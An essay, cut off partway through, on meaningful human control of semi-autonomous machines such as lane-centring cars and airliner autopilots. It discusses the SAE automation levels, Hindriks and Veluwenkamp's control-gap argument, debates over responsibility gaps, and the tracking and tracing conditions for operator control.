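# Meaningful human control of semi-autonomous machines and the operator's ability to close control gaps

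## Semi-autonomous machines and their operators

A semi-autonomous machine decides and acts on its own in some situations and relies on a human operator in others. Examples include a car that steers itself along a motorway lane and an airliner on autopilot. The operator, such as the driver or pilot, uses or supervises the machine while it runs. Enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, make the machine's operation possible but do not operate it.

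Many semi-autonomous machines would expose people to too much risk if they ran alone. The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp call this problem a control gap. The usual remedy is to keep a person ready to step in. How well this works depends on what the machine does, what it leaves to the person, and how much time the person has to respond.

### What the automation does and what it leaves over

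Adaptive cruise control looks after speed. The driver chooses a speed and a following distance. A radar, often paired with a camera, measures how far away the vehicle ahead is and how fast the gap is closing. Many times a second a computer compares the measured gap with the chosen one and calls for a little more power or a little braking. When the lane ahead clears, the car goes back to the chosen speed. (Conventional cruise control only holds a speed, whatever is in front.)

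Lane keeping assistance intervenes only when the car drifts towards a lane line without the indicator on. Its software finds the painted lines in a camera image, and the system corrects a drift by briefly nudging the steering or braking the wheels on one side. Lane centring steers all the time. Its software estimates where the middle of the lane runs and how sharply it bends ahead, and keeps adjusting the steering to follow that path. Both systems depend on painted markings, though some lane-centring systems can bridge a break in the markings for a while by following the car in front or a stored map.

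An airliner's autopilot also follows targets that the crew choose. They enter a heading, altitude or rate of climb, or load a whole route into the flight management computer, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to reach and hold those targets. Autothrust, which Boeing calls autothrottle, controls engine thrust. In some modes it varies the thrust to keep a chosen speed, but in others, as in many climbs, it holds the thrust fixed while the autopilot keeps the speed by raising or lowering the nose. A pilot who is mistaken about the mode can therefore believe that the automation is controlling the airspeed when it is not.

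The crew handle the tasks that the autopilot does not. They fly nearly every take-off by hand, agree heights and routes with air traffic control, steer round storms, set the flaps and landing gear, and decide whether to land or go around. They also watch the automation. If the airspeed sensors disagree, for instance, the autopilot will typically disconnect with an alarm, and the crew must immediately fly the aeroplane themselves.

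Commercial aviation is an encouraging precedent. In *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues trace its automation back to the Second World War. They say its safety record is very good largely because engineers automated simple tasks step by step, the industry learned from small incidents, and control centres strictly controlled the conditions in which aircraft flew. Cars have few of these advantages. Most drivers have no training on the particular system and no colleague beside them, and a car in traffic is usually within a few seconds of something it could hit.

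### The levels of driving automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard usually called J3016, provides the common vocabulary for cars. It classifies automation by how the driver and the system divide the work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, and responding to what happens there. It does not count choosing the destination as part of driving.

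| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when the automation cannot go on | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | No limit by design |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Driver, when asked | Limited |
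| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car may run at Level 0 in town and Level 2 on the motorway. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 on its own and Level 2 when combined with lane centring. Lane keeping assistance has no level because it intervenes only for a moment. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation...*, uses Waymo's driverless taxis as the familiar example of Level 4 and considers Level 5 still hard to achieve.

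The main change for the operator comes between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2 the driver must supervise throughout, because the feature can recognise only some of the things a driver should respond to. The driver has to watch for the rest and step in at once, with or without a prompt. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching, but must be able to drive and must respond when the system issues a request to take over. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which a person can notice ringing without having monitored it. The Level 3 system has to detect that it is nearing its limits, issue the request in good time, and go on driving for at least several seconds afterwards. Some events, such as a burst tyre, need no request, because the person in the driver's seat should feel the car pull and act.

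Even specialists confuse Level 2 with Level 3. A summary table by Hoem and colleagues shows the human monitoring all the time at Level 3. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025), a paper from Delft University of Technology, describes Level 3 as driving under human supervision. Under the standard, however, a Level 3 user need not supervise. The distinction matters because the two levels make different demands. A Level 2 driver must pay unbroken attention to a task that the system is performing, while a Level 3 user who may have been reading a message must make sense of a traffic situation within seconds. Evidence that people do badly at one of these tasks does not by itself show that they do badly at the other.

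The levels also reflect what a manufacturer intends, and testing cannot determine them. Under the standard, someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still its "fallback-ready user". A level thus defines the driver's role without establishing whether drivers perform it. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) examined how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scheme and found a discrepancy between the clarity it offers and what these groups understand. They add, however, that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

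In 2026 the private car market is moving towards Level 2. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that BMW was discontinuing its Level 3 system in the revised 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz would probably drop its Drive Pilot system from the S-Class and EQS. The equipment cost €6,000 to €7,000 and worked only on approved roads in good weather. According to WardsAuto, the American S-Class gets a "Level 2++" system instead, a label the standard does not include, while Mercedes develops a faster Level 3 system and a driverless taxi. In November, Autohaus described both makers as having left Level 3 for the time being (*Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, 2026).

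Liability is part of the reason. According to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system drives, but the driver remains responsible at Level 2. A United Nations regulation on driver assistance, R171, now allows hands-free motorway driving and lane changes initiated by the system, provided the car constantly monitors the driver. The driver may have very little to do with their hands or feet but must still supervise all of the driving.

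### Limits, loops and takeovers

Features at Levels 1 to 4 each have an operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed them, such as road type, speed, weather, light and lane markings. Level 3 and Level 4 features monitor these limits and will not engage outside them. The standard does not require this of Level 1 and Level 2 features, and the driver decides whether it is appropriate to use them. A Level 2 car can therefore leave its domain without any indication on the dashboard.

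Engineers and military planners also describe the human as in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop takes part in the control, so the machine's action includes or waits for theirs. A person on the loop watches a machine that acts by itself and can overrule it. A person out of the loop does neither. Hoem and colleagues place the Level 2 driver in the loop, the Level 3 driver on it and the Level 4 occupant out of it. That seems generous for a hands-free Level 2 car, whose driver is on the loop at best. A driver whose mind has wandered is out of the loop, whatever the level prescribes.

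A takeover is the moment at which the operator resumes control from the automation. It may follow a takeover request (a "request to intervene" in the standard), such as a chime and a message on the display, or it may come unprompted because the driver has seen something. A silent failure is an automation error that comes with no warning, so the operator has to notice it unaided. SAE International does not count a passing lapse by a Level 1 or Level 2 feature as a "system failure" if the lapse comes from the feature's design limits. For example, software that briefly loses a faint lane line has not failed under this definition, even though the driver still has to intervene.

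### A bend with worn markings

Suppose a car with lane centring and adaptive cruise control is travelling at 80 km/h on a country road. It reaches a bend with a radius of 300 metres, where traffic has worn away the lane markings. The software can no longer detect them and keeps the wheel straight, so the car heads toward the oncoming lane on the outside of the bend while the dashboard symbol stays green.

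A car that goes straight where the road curves moves sideways relative to its lane by roughly v²t²/2R after t seconds, where v is the speed and R the radius of the bend. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.8, the car has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. At this speed it reaches the edge of its lane in about one second and is entirely in the oncoming lane after 1.8 seconds. If the software detects only half the curvature, so that the car turns too little, the car still reaches the edge in about 1.4 seconds.

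In that time the driver has to notice that the wheel is not turning correctly, decide whether the software is about to recover and whether to steer, brake or do both, then grip and turn the wheel, perhaps against the resistance of the steering motor. If the first clue is the car's own movement, there is hardly time for any of this. But a driver who sees from 100 metres away that the lane markings end has four and a half seconds before the bend and can take over while the car is still in its lane. Most of the margin comes from watching the road and knowing that this car needs lane markings, and moving the hands quickly adds little.

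The same bend poses a different problem at Level 3. In a nearly identical example from SAE International, the system bridges a short stretch of faded lines by using map data or following the vehicle ahead, and issues a request to intervene if the lines stay hidden for longer. According to EVMagz, Drive Pilot gave drivers up to 10 seconds to respond. A car at 80 km/h travels about 220 metres in 10 seconds.

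Enablers could also have dealt with the bend beforehand. The manufacturer could have made the feature sound an alarm when it lost the line, or restricted it to roads with good markings. The road authority could have repainted the line. *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper by Calvert, Johnsen and George on keeping humans in control of such cars, lists good road markings among the things that help an automated vehicle drive only where it is safe.

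### Responsibility gaps and the origin of "meaningful human control"

If the car on the bend hits a cyclist, most people will look first to the driver. Philosophers had begun to doubt this kind of answer before such cars were on sale. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that the ordinary practice of holding a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does is fair only while those people can predict and control its behaviour. He argued that they no longer can when the machine goes on learning in use. This creates a responsibility gap, in which blame for a harm seems fitting but no one can fairly be blamed.

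In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered an autonomous weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that it could choose wrongly, the commanding officer did not pick the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

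The campaign against autonomous weapons produced the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British organisation that works on the harm weapons do, was using it by 2013. Calvert and colleagues date it to 2015, when an open letter from scientists and entrepreneurs called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control, but diplomats had already been discussing the idea for some time. Also in 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* proposed that such control should require operators to make informed and conscious decisions, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether an attack is lawful. It should also require that the weapon be designed and tested for effective control and that operators be properly trained to use it.

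Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for United Nations talks in Geneva, derive the demand for meaningful human control from two premises. First, most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Second, a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding what is going on, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. They ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. What they count as timely depends on the case and can range from picoseconds to days. They concede that "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept needs further definition, and that people disagree about what humans should control.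 Article 36, for example, wanted human control over individual attacks.

A driver's hand on the wheel does not prove that the driver is in control. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave "meaningful human control" a philosophical definition, based on two conditions called tracking and tracing, that was meant to cover cars as well as weapons. Hoem and colleagues also apply the idea to ships, trains and aircraft, and allow that the responsible human may be a designer or producer. SAE International, an engineering standards body, strongly discourages saying that a driver or a system "has control", because the term has different meanings in law, engineering and ordinary speech.

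The Delft paper *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* reports a workshop at which 11 invited experts from research, industry and government judged that drivers of cars already on the road often lack meaningful control at Levels 2 and 3. The experts pointed to mismatches between what the task demands, what drivers can do, and what drivers understand of the system, and said that some drivers do not know which mode the car is in. This was the opinion of a small panel, and the workshop did not measure drivers' performance.

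## The argument that the operator must be able to close the gap

A driver who has about one second to correct a car on a worn bend is badly placed to prevent a crash. On Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's account, something is already morally wrong with such an arrangement even if the car never hits anyone, and the fault usually lies with the enablers. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, introduced the control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, compared machines with organisations such as companies and states, and listed four ways to close a gap in either. Applied to semi-autonomous machines, their argument runs roughly like this:

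1. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine without it can at most emulate it, that is, behave as if it had it.
2. An agent has a control gap exactly when its causal control is less than the moral control it ought to have or emulate.
3. An agent with a control gap exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk, and any agent that does so has a control gap.
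4. Somebody therefore has a duty to prevent or close the gap. For a machine, that duty falls on its enablers.
5. A semi-autonomous machine may have a gap by itself, but machine and operator together can emulate enough moral control if the design gives the operator meaningful human control.

It follows that enablers who count on the operator to close the gap must make sure that the operator can do it. Most of this argument is conceptual and moral, but the last premise is partly about what people can do, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks offer no evidence for it. They write that operators who can interact suitably with the machine will be able to intervene and prevent accidents. This is close to true by definition, and it leaves open whether actual drivers and pilots can interact suitably with the machine.

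### Control, risk and duty

Causal control requires only that the agent's actions bring about the result. Lane-centring software, for example, has causal control over the steering wheel. Moral control requires the agent to recognise moral reasons and act on them, as a driver does who sees a cyclist, understands that the cyclist could die, and steers away. The 2023 paper used the term "guidance control", which comes from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The 2024 paper switched to "moral control" to stay neutral about what kind of control responsibility requires.

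How much moral control an agent should have depends on the risk it poses. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks illustrate this with a drunk driver. Alcohol has weakened his ability to take account of other people's safety and react in time, so he has less moral control than he should and exposes others to excessive risk. They contrast him with a sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes. She is not to blame, and they infer that the risk she posed was acceptable, even if the result was terrible.

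That inference goes from blamelessness to acceptable risk. For machines, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reason in the opposite direction. If the machine's risk was acceptable, they argue, a crash was a mere accident and nobody is to blame. The account needs an independent standard of acceptable risk to avoid circularity, but it does not supply one. They say that the limit on acceptable risk can differ between kinds of agent and may be stricter for machines, because people may forgive flaws that are part of being human but not comparable flaws that a machine need not have.

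Proposals for the limit vary widely. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) described a debate over whether self-driving cars should be 10%, 90% or even 99.9% safer than human drivers before they may use the roads. The strictest figure permits one nine-hundredth of the risk that the mildest permits. Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the Gaps* observes that, in practice, governments and authorities express society's expectations about residual risk in standards and regulations. They therefore set the limit, though they could set it in the wrong place.

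Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the duty to avoid or resolve control gaps the duty of moral control. It is a second-order duty. A driver has a first-order duty not to hit a cyclist, and a second-order duty to be able to fulfil the first, for instance by staying sober. People bear the duty of moral control for themselves, but for machines the enablers bear it: designers, engineers and manufacturers are responsible for the machine's construction, regulators for whether and where people may use it, and governments for the roads it runs on.

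The paper is not quite consistent here, because it refers to the artificial agent's own first-order obligations but also says that only a moral agent can bear moral responsibilities. The argument still works if the first-order duty belongs to people, who must not endanger cyclists, whether with their machines or by their own driving.

The driver of a semi-autonomous car is a moral agent and so shares the duty. Drivers must be sober and awake, and should know roughly what the feature can do. But if an ordinary, sober, informed driver cannot do what the design requires, more effort will not close the gap. Only the enablers can change the design, the training or the conditions of use.

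A control gap can also be latent, existing without having led to any accident or mistake. A car that cannot cope with worn markings has a gap when it leaves the factory, even if its first owner never drives where the markings are worn. A few thousand kilometres without an accident or mistake is therefore weak evidence that a particular car and driver have no gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that the enablers are in principle directly to blame for the gap and, if it leads to a crash, indirectly to blame for the crash.

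The operator's ability to close the gap also affects how much they are to blame. When bad management leaves staff short of supplies or under too much pressure, they may make mistakes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that this excuses the staff, because the obstacle was beyond their control. The same reasoning should excuse a driver who got no warning and had one second to react, but not one who had seen the worn markings from 100 metres away and carried on reading a message.

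### Why the pair can do what the machine cannot

The driver already has moral control, but the driver's judgement must be able to affect the steering in time. The car keeps the steering steady, while the driver understands that a person on the road matters and that the car is about to endanger one. If the driver can see the problem, knows how the car will behave and can change its course, the car and driver together act much as a competent moral agent would. If any of these conditions is missing, they do not act like one together, even though the driver is a moral agent.

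For this reason, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks require more than supervision. Operators must understand how the machine works and how they can influence it in light of the relevant reasons, and its actions should be traceable to an operator or enabler who is aware of this. These requirements come from the tracking and tracing conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the 2018 paper by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which aimed to avoid unreasonable risks and to keep human responsibility from disappearing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks present meaningful human control as a proposal for closing responsibility gaps, which they have adapted to control gaps, but reducing risk was also part of its original purpose.

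### Four ways to close a gap

Enablers can close a control gap by increasing the control the machine has or emulates, or by reducing the risk so that less control is needed. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe two methods of each kind.

The most ambitious method of increasing control is to give the machine moral agency of its own. This is realistic for organisations, because many philosophers already regard companies as moral agents. It was not an option for machines in 2024, when Veluwenkamp and Hindriks judged that machines had very limited moral control, if any. They wonder in a footnote whether a machine with full moral agency might also suffer from weakness of will, or have a bad will. The other method is to give the operator meaningful human control, so that machine and operator emulate moral control together.

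Safety engineering reduces the risk by surrounding the machine with barriers. A proactive barrier, such as sensors at a building site's entrance that check for tagged safety helmets, prevents a dangerous event. A reactive barrier, such as a backup generator in a power cut, limits the damage afterwards. On the worn bend, an alarm that sounds when the software loses the lane line would be proactive, and a bonnet that softens a cyclist's impact would be reactive.

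Social control changes the conditions in which the machine operates, through law or industry self-regulation. Regulators can keep drones away from built-up areas, for example, or confine lane centring to roads with good markings. The methods can be combined. A law that requires automatic emergency braking uses both social control and safety engineering.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not rank these methods, and they give no reason to prefer relying on the operator. Enablers must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but they may use any method that works. The operator has to close a gap only if the machine alone is too risky and the barriers and limits on its use do not remove all of the excess risk. The excess risk that remains is the residual control gap. If there is none, the machine needs no operator for this purpose, and the driver's skill does not matter.

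A human operator is a sensible choice where people notice what the machine misses and have time to act. For example, a driver can see from a distance that the lane markings end, while software that needs the markings may detect this only when they are gone. A human operator is a poor choice where the correction has to come within a fraction of a second, or where a barrier would do the same job more reliably. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) adds that designers who allocate moral tasks to people must not set them an impossible task, such as when a car unexpectedly hands full control to the driver in difficult motorway traffic.

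*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, a review of documented accidents, suggests that carmakers and regulators have not always respected this constraint. It found a discrepancy between drivers' responsibility and their ability to fulfil it. The discrepancy became evident only when the researchers asked whether anybody had meaningful human control, not when they considered operational control.

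Making the operator legally responsible does not close a control gap. The philosopher Christian List proposes that society allow autonomous machines in high-stakes settings only if they, or at least their legal representatives, can answer for what they do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that this may settle who is responsible but does not fix the shortage of control. Similarly, holding the driver of a Level 2 car liable for every crash may make some drivers more careful, but it does not give them more time to react.

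### How good the operator has to be

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a car with lane centring makes 10 dangerous errors per million kilometres, even with its barriers and the limits on its use, and that 0.5 uncorrected errors per million kilometres is acceptable. The residual control gap is then 9.5 errors per million kilometres. If the machine makes e errors and the operator catches a share c of them, e(1 − c) errors remain. If the acceptable number is a, the operator must catch a share of at least 1 − a/e to close the gap, which is 95% in this example.

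Now suppose the engineers reduce the errors from 10 to 1. The operator needs to catch only half of them. But an operator who rarely has to intervene may get out of practice, and the table (also invented) shows how much depends on whether that happens.

| Machine's errors per million km | Share the operator catches | Errors left uncorrected | Acceptable (0.5 or fewer)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | Yes, just |
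| 1 | 95% | 0.05 | Yes |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | Yes, just |
| 1 | 40% | 0.6 | No |

In the last row, the machine makes a tenth as many errors as it did at the beginning, but the pair is riskier because the share of errors the operator misses has risen twelvefold, from 5% to 60%. The pair becomes riskier whenever that share grows by a larger factor than the machine's errors shrink. Experiments are needed to find out whether skill and vigilance fade this much in practice.

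Because errors are rare, drivers could plausibly lose some practice at handling them. A driver who covers 15,000 kilometres a year with the feature on would meet an error about every seven years before the improvement and one in 67 years after it. Most drivers would then never meet an error, and those who did would be handling one for the first time.

The operator's catch rate can fall even if the operator is as good as ever. Suppose that nine of the original ten errors were obvious and one was subtle, and that the driver caught all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones. This gives the 95% in the first row. If the engineers then remove the nine obvious errors, the driver's catch rate drops to 50%, and 0.5 errors per million kilometres remain, exactly as before. The engineers have eliminated nine tenths of the machine's errors without making anyone safer, because they removed the errors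 that drivers were already correcting. (The drivers do have less work.)

An average can also hide a gap. If nine drivers in ten catch every error and the tenth catches half, the average is 95% and the fleet meets the limit. But the less attentive drivers still leave 5 errors per million kilometres uncorrected, ten times the acceptable number. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat a machine and its operators as one system, so each system with a less attentive driver seems to have a control gap, whatever the fleet's average.

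The formula leaves out the harm operators do by intervening wrongly, for example by grabbing the wheel when the car was right. If the driver in the last row prevents 0.4 crashes per million kilometres but causes 0.5 new ones, the car would be safer if the driver did not intervene, though still not safe enough. The formula also treats every error as equally serious, which no real assessment could do.

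### If nothing closes the gap

If neither the operator nor any other means reduces the risk to the acceptable level, the duty of moral control requires the enablers not to run the machine in those conditions. A manufacturer might have to disable lane centring on roads without good markings, or withdraw it altogether.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks present themselves as opponents of such pessimism. They call Sparrow's rejection of autonomous weapons "fatalism" and say that fatalists overreact by assuming the risks are bound to be too high. But this objection applies only to fatalism as a general position. If nobody can close the gap for a particular machine, their own premises lead to the same conclusion as Sparrow's, on grounds of risk instead of blame. A regulator can always close even this gap through social control by prohibiting the machine, but only because the machine then no longer runs.

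If the driver could not have done what the design required, the driver is excused from blame, and the enablers who relied on the driver have failed in their duty. They cannot defend themselves by citing a manual that told the driver to be ready at all times. At most, they could argue that they had good evidence that drivers would cope, though it later turned out to be wrong.

### Whether responsibility gaps exist

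Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want the debate to centre on control gaps instead of responsibility gaps, which they argue do not exist. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can bear the blame. They give three main arguments.

The incoherence argument is meant to show that fitting but unattributable blame is a contradiction. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, a principle known as "reason implies can". So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it.

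The argument is incomplete as it stands. Suppose that a company is a moral agent, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks believe many are. Then it may be fitting to blame the company even though no individual human being is to blame. Both parts of their definition are then true without contradiction. To derive a contradiction, they must add that the artificial agent cannot bear the blame either. This is plausible for a car, so the argument can still work for machines.

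"Reason implies can" is also open to doubt. A man who has gambled away the money he owes still seems to have a reason to repay it. Defenders of responsibility gaps could say that blame is similar: the harm warrants blame even when there is no one to receive it, and that absence is what makes the gap troubling. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that they use "fitting" in a sense that is tied to reasons. This protects their argument but limits it to responsibility gaps defined in that sense.

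The argument does not apply to some other definitions of a gap. *Responsibility gaps*, a 2024 overview by Da Silva, describes a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can attribute to people and the amount that robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. Intuitions can coherently support attributing more responsibility than the theories allow. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge in a footnote that there are other useful conceptions of responsibility gaps, but they are concerned only with those that involve a shortfall in responsibility.

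The remaining arguments depend less on a definition. According to the no-blame argument, people are too quick to conclude that somebody must be to blame when something terrible happens. The person involved may have had a justification, such as a more important obligation, or an excuse, such as coercion or ignorance that was not their fault. An agent that lacks moral control, such as a small child or a present-day machine, is exempt from blame.

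According to the indirect-blame argument, people also give up too soon when they look for someone to blame. A driver too drunk to control the car is still to blame for having got into it. Someone else may also be to blame, such as a person who sabotaged the car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a factory where a machine injured a worker after managers and safety officers failed to put in crucial protections. The machine's operators have an excuse, because the protections were not their job, but the managers and safety officers do not. Likewise, if a self-driving car crashes because its engineers were negligent, they are to blame even though they were not at the scene.

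This also answers the worry that companies will use autonomous machines to escape blame. Someone who sets up a machine to do wrong for that purpose is to blame for setting it up.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, similarly argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap. It distinguishes the absence of a responsible person from the difficulty of finding one. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 with its bow doors open, and nearly 200 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, no one had checked them, and the designers had made mistakes. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility.

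Defenders of responsibility gaps have their strongest case when everyone was careful. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, mentions self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably have predicted. Imagine that the manufacturer tested such a car thoroughly, the regulator approved it, and its occupant used it properly, but it misreads a shadow and kills a cyclist. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have to say that the risk was either unacceptable, in which case the enablers are to blame, or acceptable, in which case the death was an accident. A defender can reply that the death differs from one caused by lightning, because people put the machine on the road knowing that it would sometimes make fatal errors no one could foresee, and they made money from it. Calling the death a mere accident assumes that they owed the cyclist nothing more than a low risk.

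The public may well side with the defender. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* discusses John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people strongly want to punish someone for the harm a robot has done but can find no appropriate target. It adds that many people are unlikely to be satisfied with compensating the victims through a tax or compulsory insurance.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the reasoning behind such reactions the anthropomorphic mistake. They think Sparrow made it when he compared an autonomous weapon with a soldier who commits a war crime. They reply that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child, and no one sees a puzzling shortage of blame when a young child causes harm. The comparison is only partly convincing because machines, unlike children, are manufactured for sale, but this difference suggests that the manufacturer may be responsible.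 Gong (2025) proposes that, when no one seems responsible, responsibility should go primarily to those who voluntarily exercised the earlier control that made the situation uncontrollable and who expected to benefit from doing so. If that is right, the careful manufacturer does bear some responsibility, and there is still no gap.

On balance, the case against responsibility gaps is strong where identifiable enablers made real choices, as they do with cars. It is weaker when applied to every form of responsibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes gaps in several forms of responsibility and criticises attempts to dismiss the problem or reduce it to one of its dimensions. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks discuss blame, and their arguments do not show that the other gaps do not exist.

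Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, question the usual explanation of the responsibility gap, which is that people cannot know or control what AI systems will do. They call this a red herring because evidence from the cognitive sciences shows that people have very similar difficulties knowing and controlling their own actions. This makes it harder to argue that a machine's unpredictability alone creates a responsibility gap. It is also a reason not to design cars that depend on the driver having perfect self-control.

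The dispute matters for operators because, if people want someone to punish and the enablers are far away, the operator is the obvious candidate. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with technologies such as drone swarms for disaster response, uses the established term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest the system absorbs the blame for failures that the wider system produced. Its example is an operator blamed for approving a casualty's triage category with no means of checking it. Keeping a human in place so that someone will be responsible can therefore make matters worse, unless that human can also do the job.

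### The employee who makes few mistakes

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, accept that society must tolerate some risk but object to what Hindriks and Veluwenkamp conclude from it. They give the example of an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average. If this employee commits a moral wrong, the good record does not make the wrong an accident. Similarly, they argue, a machine's low risk may be a reason to use it but cannot excuse the harm it does in a particular case.

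Veluwenkamp and Hindriks take the objection to be that their account would admit any machine that makes fewer mistakes than humans. They answer that they are not committed to this, because the standard for machines may well be higher than for people. This answers the objection, since a machine can be safer than the average driver and still have a control gap. But an uncomfortable consequence is that the duty of moral control could require enablers to withdraw a machine even when the human drivers who replace it would cause more deaths.

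The example of the employee raises a different problem, which a stricter standard does not solve. Some harm will occur below any limit, however low, and Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke ask who answers for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give a better reply elsewhere in their paper, where they argue that the employee is a moral agent who can commit a wrong, while a machine without moral control is exempt from moral responsibility. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also deny that present or foreseeable machines are moral agents, so their analogy does not carry over directly.

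Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke would say that the user is responsible. On their theory, only those who can recognise other people's rights, and can face blame or punishment for violating them, have a right to act freely in society. A machine cannot do this. When people use one for their own purposes, they lend it their right to act and are responsible for what it does with that right. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke think that holding users responsible promotes responsible use and indirectly encourages companies to make safer machines.

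The proposal guarantees that someone is always responsible. For semi-autonomous cars, though, it would put the blame for a silent failure on the driver, who may have had only a second to respond and no say in the design. That is hard to accept if blame requires a fair chance to avoid the harm. It also fits poorly with the purpose of the duty of moral control, since the manufacturer has more power than the driver to reduce the risk.

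### Veluwenkamp's revision

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) recommended doing without the notion of a responsibility gap, but Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposed to repair it. He compares the definitions in use and concludes that the current concept is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A *control misalignment* concerns how control is distributed, and is meant to guide the development and oversight of artificial agents.

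Recent usage supports his diagnosis. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* defines a responsibility gap as a harm that cannot be attributed to a single identifiable agent because agency is spread across designers, data, training, deployment and use. That definition would make the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster a responsibility gap, although several people were plainly responsible. Matthias and Sparrow meant something much more radical, that no one could fairly be blamed.

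On the worn bend, investigators would face an epistemic responsibility gap if they could not tell whether the camera's supplier, the carmaker's software team or the road authority was at fault. There would presumably be a control misalignment if the software steered while the driver, who was supposed to correct it, had neither a warning nor enough time. Better crash data might show who was at fault, but the next driver would still have only one second to correct the steering.

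## What makes an operator's control meaningful

The driver on the worn bend can turn the wheel at any moment. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain why this may not be enough control for responsibility. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp adapted that account when they made meaningful human control one of their four ways to close a control gap, so the conditions for such control determine what enablers owe the operator.

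### Why presence and influence are not enough

A person in the loop may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters most morally. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the person may have too little information, or too few options, to use that influence well, like the operator in Roff and Moyes's briefing who merely presses a "fire" button on cue. A driver who can switch off lane centring but cannot tell when the software no longer detects the lane line is not much better off.

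A person who deliberately makes a large difference to what a system does still lacks meaningful control if they cannot respond properly in the circumstances or misjudge what the system can do. A driver who deliberately switches on lane centring, for example, largely determines what the car does next, but that decision is based on a mistake if the driver believes the feature can follow any road.

The law reflects this difference. Strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that rules that hold operators responsible without requiring these conditions may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

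### Guidance control

Their positive account starts from the theory of moral responsibility that Fischer and Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, so they think people can be responsible even for actions that ordinary causes fully explain. If responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causation, people might lose responsibility for decisions they left to a machine. For a compatibilist, responsibility depends on how the process leading to an action works, and a machine can be part of that process.

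On this theory, responsibility for an action requires guidance control over it, and the mechanism that produced the action (deliberation or habit, for example) must meet two requirements. First, it must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances it would recognise strong reasons for or against the action and lead the person to act accordingly. An agoraphobic who cannot make himself go out to help someone in the street may fully see the reason to help, but he is unable to act on it.

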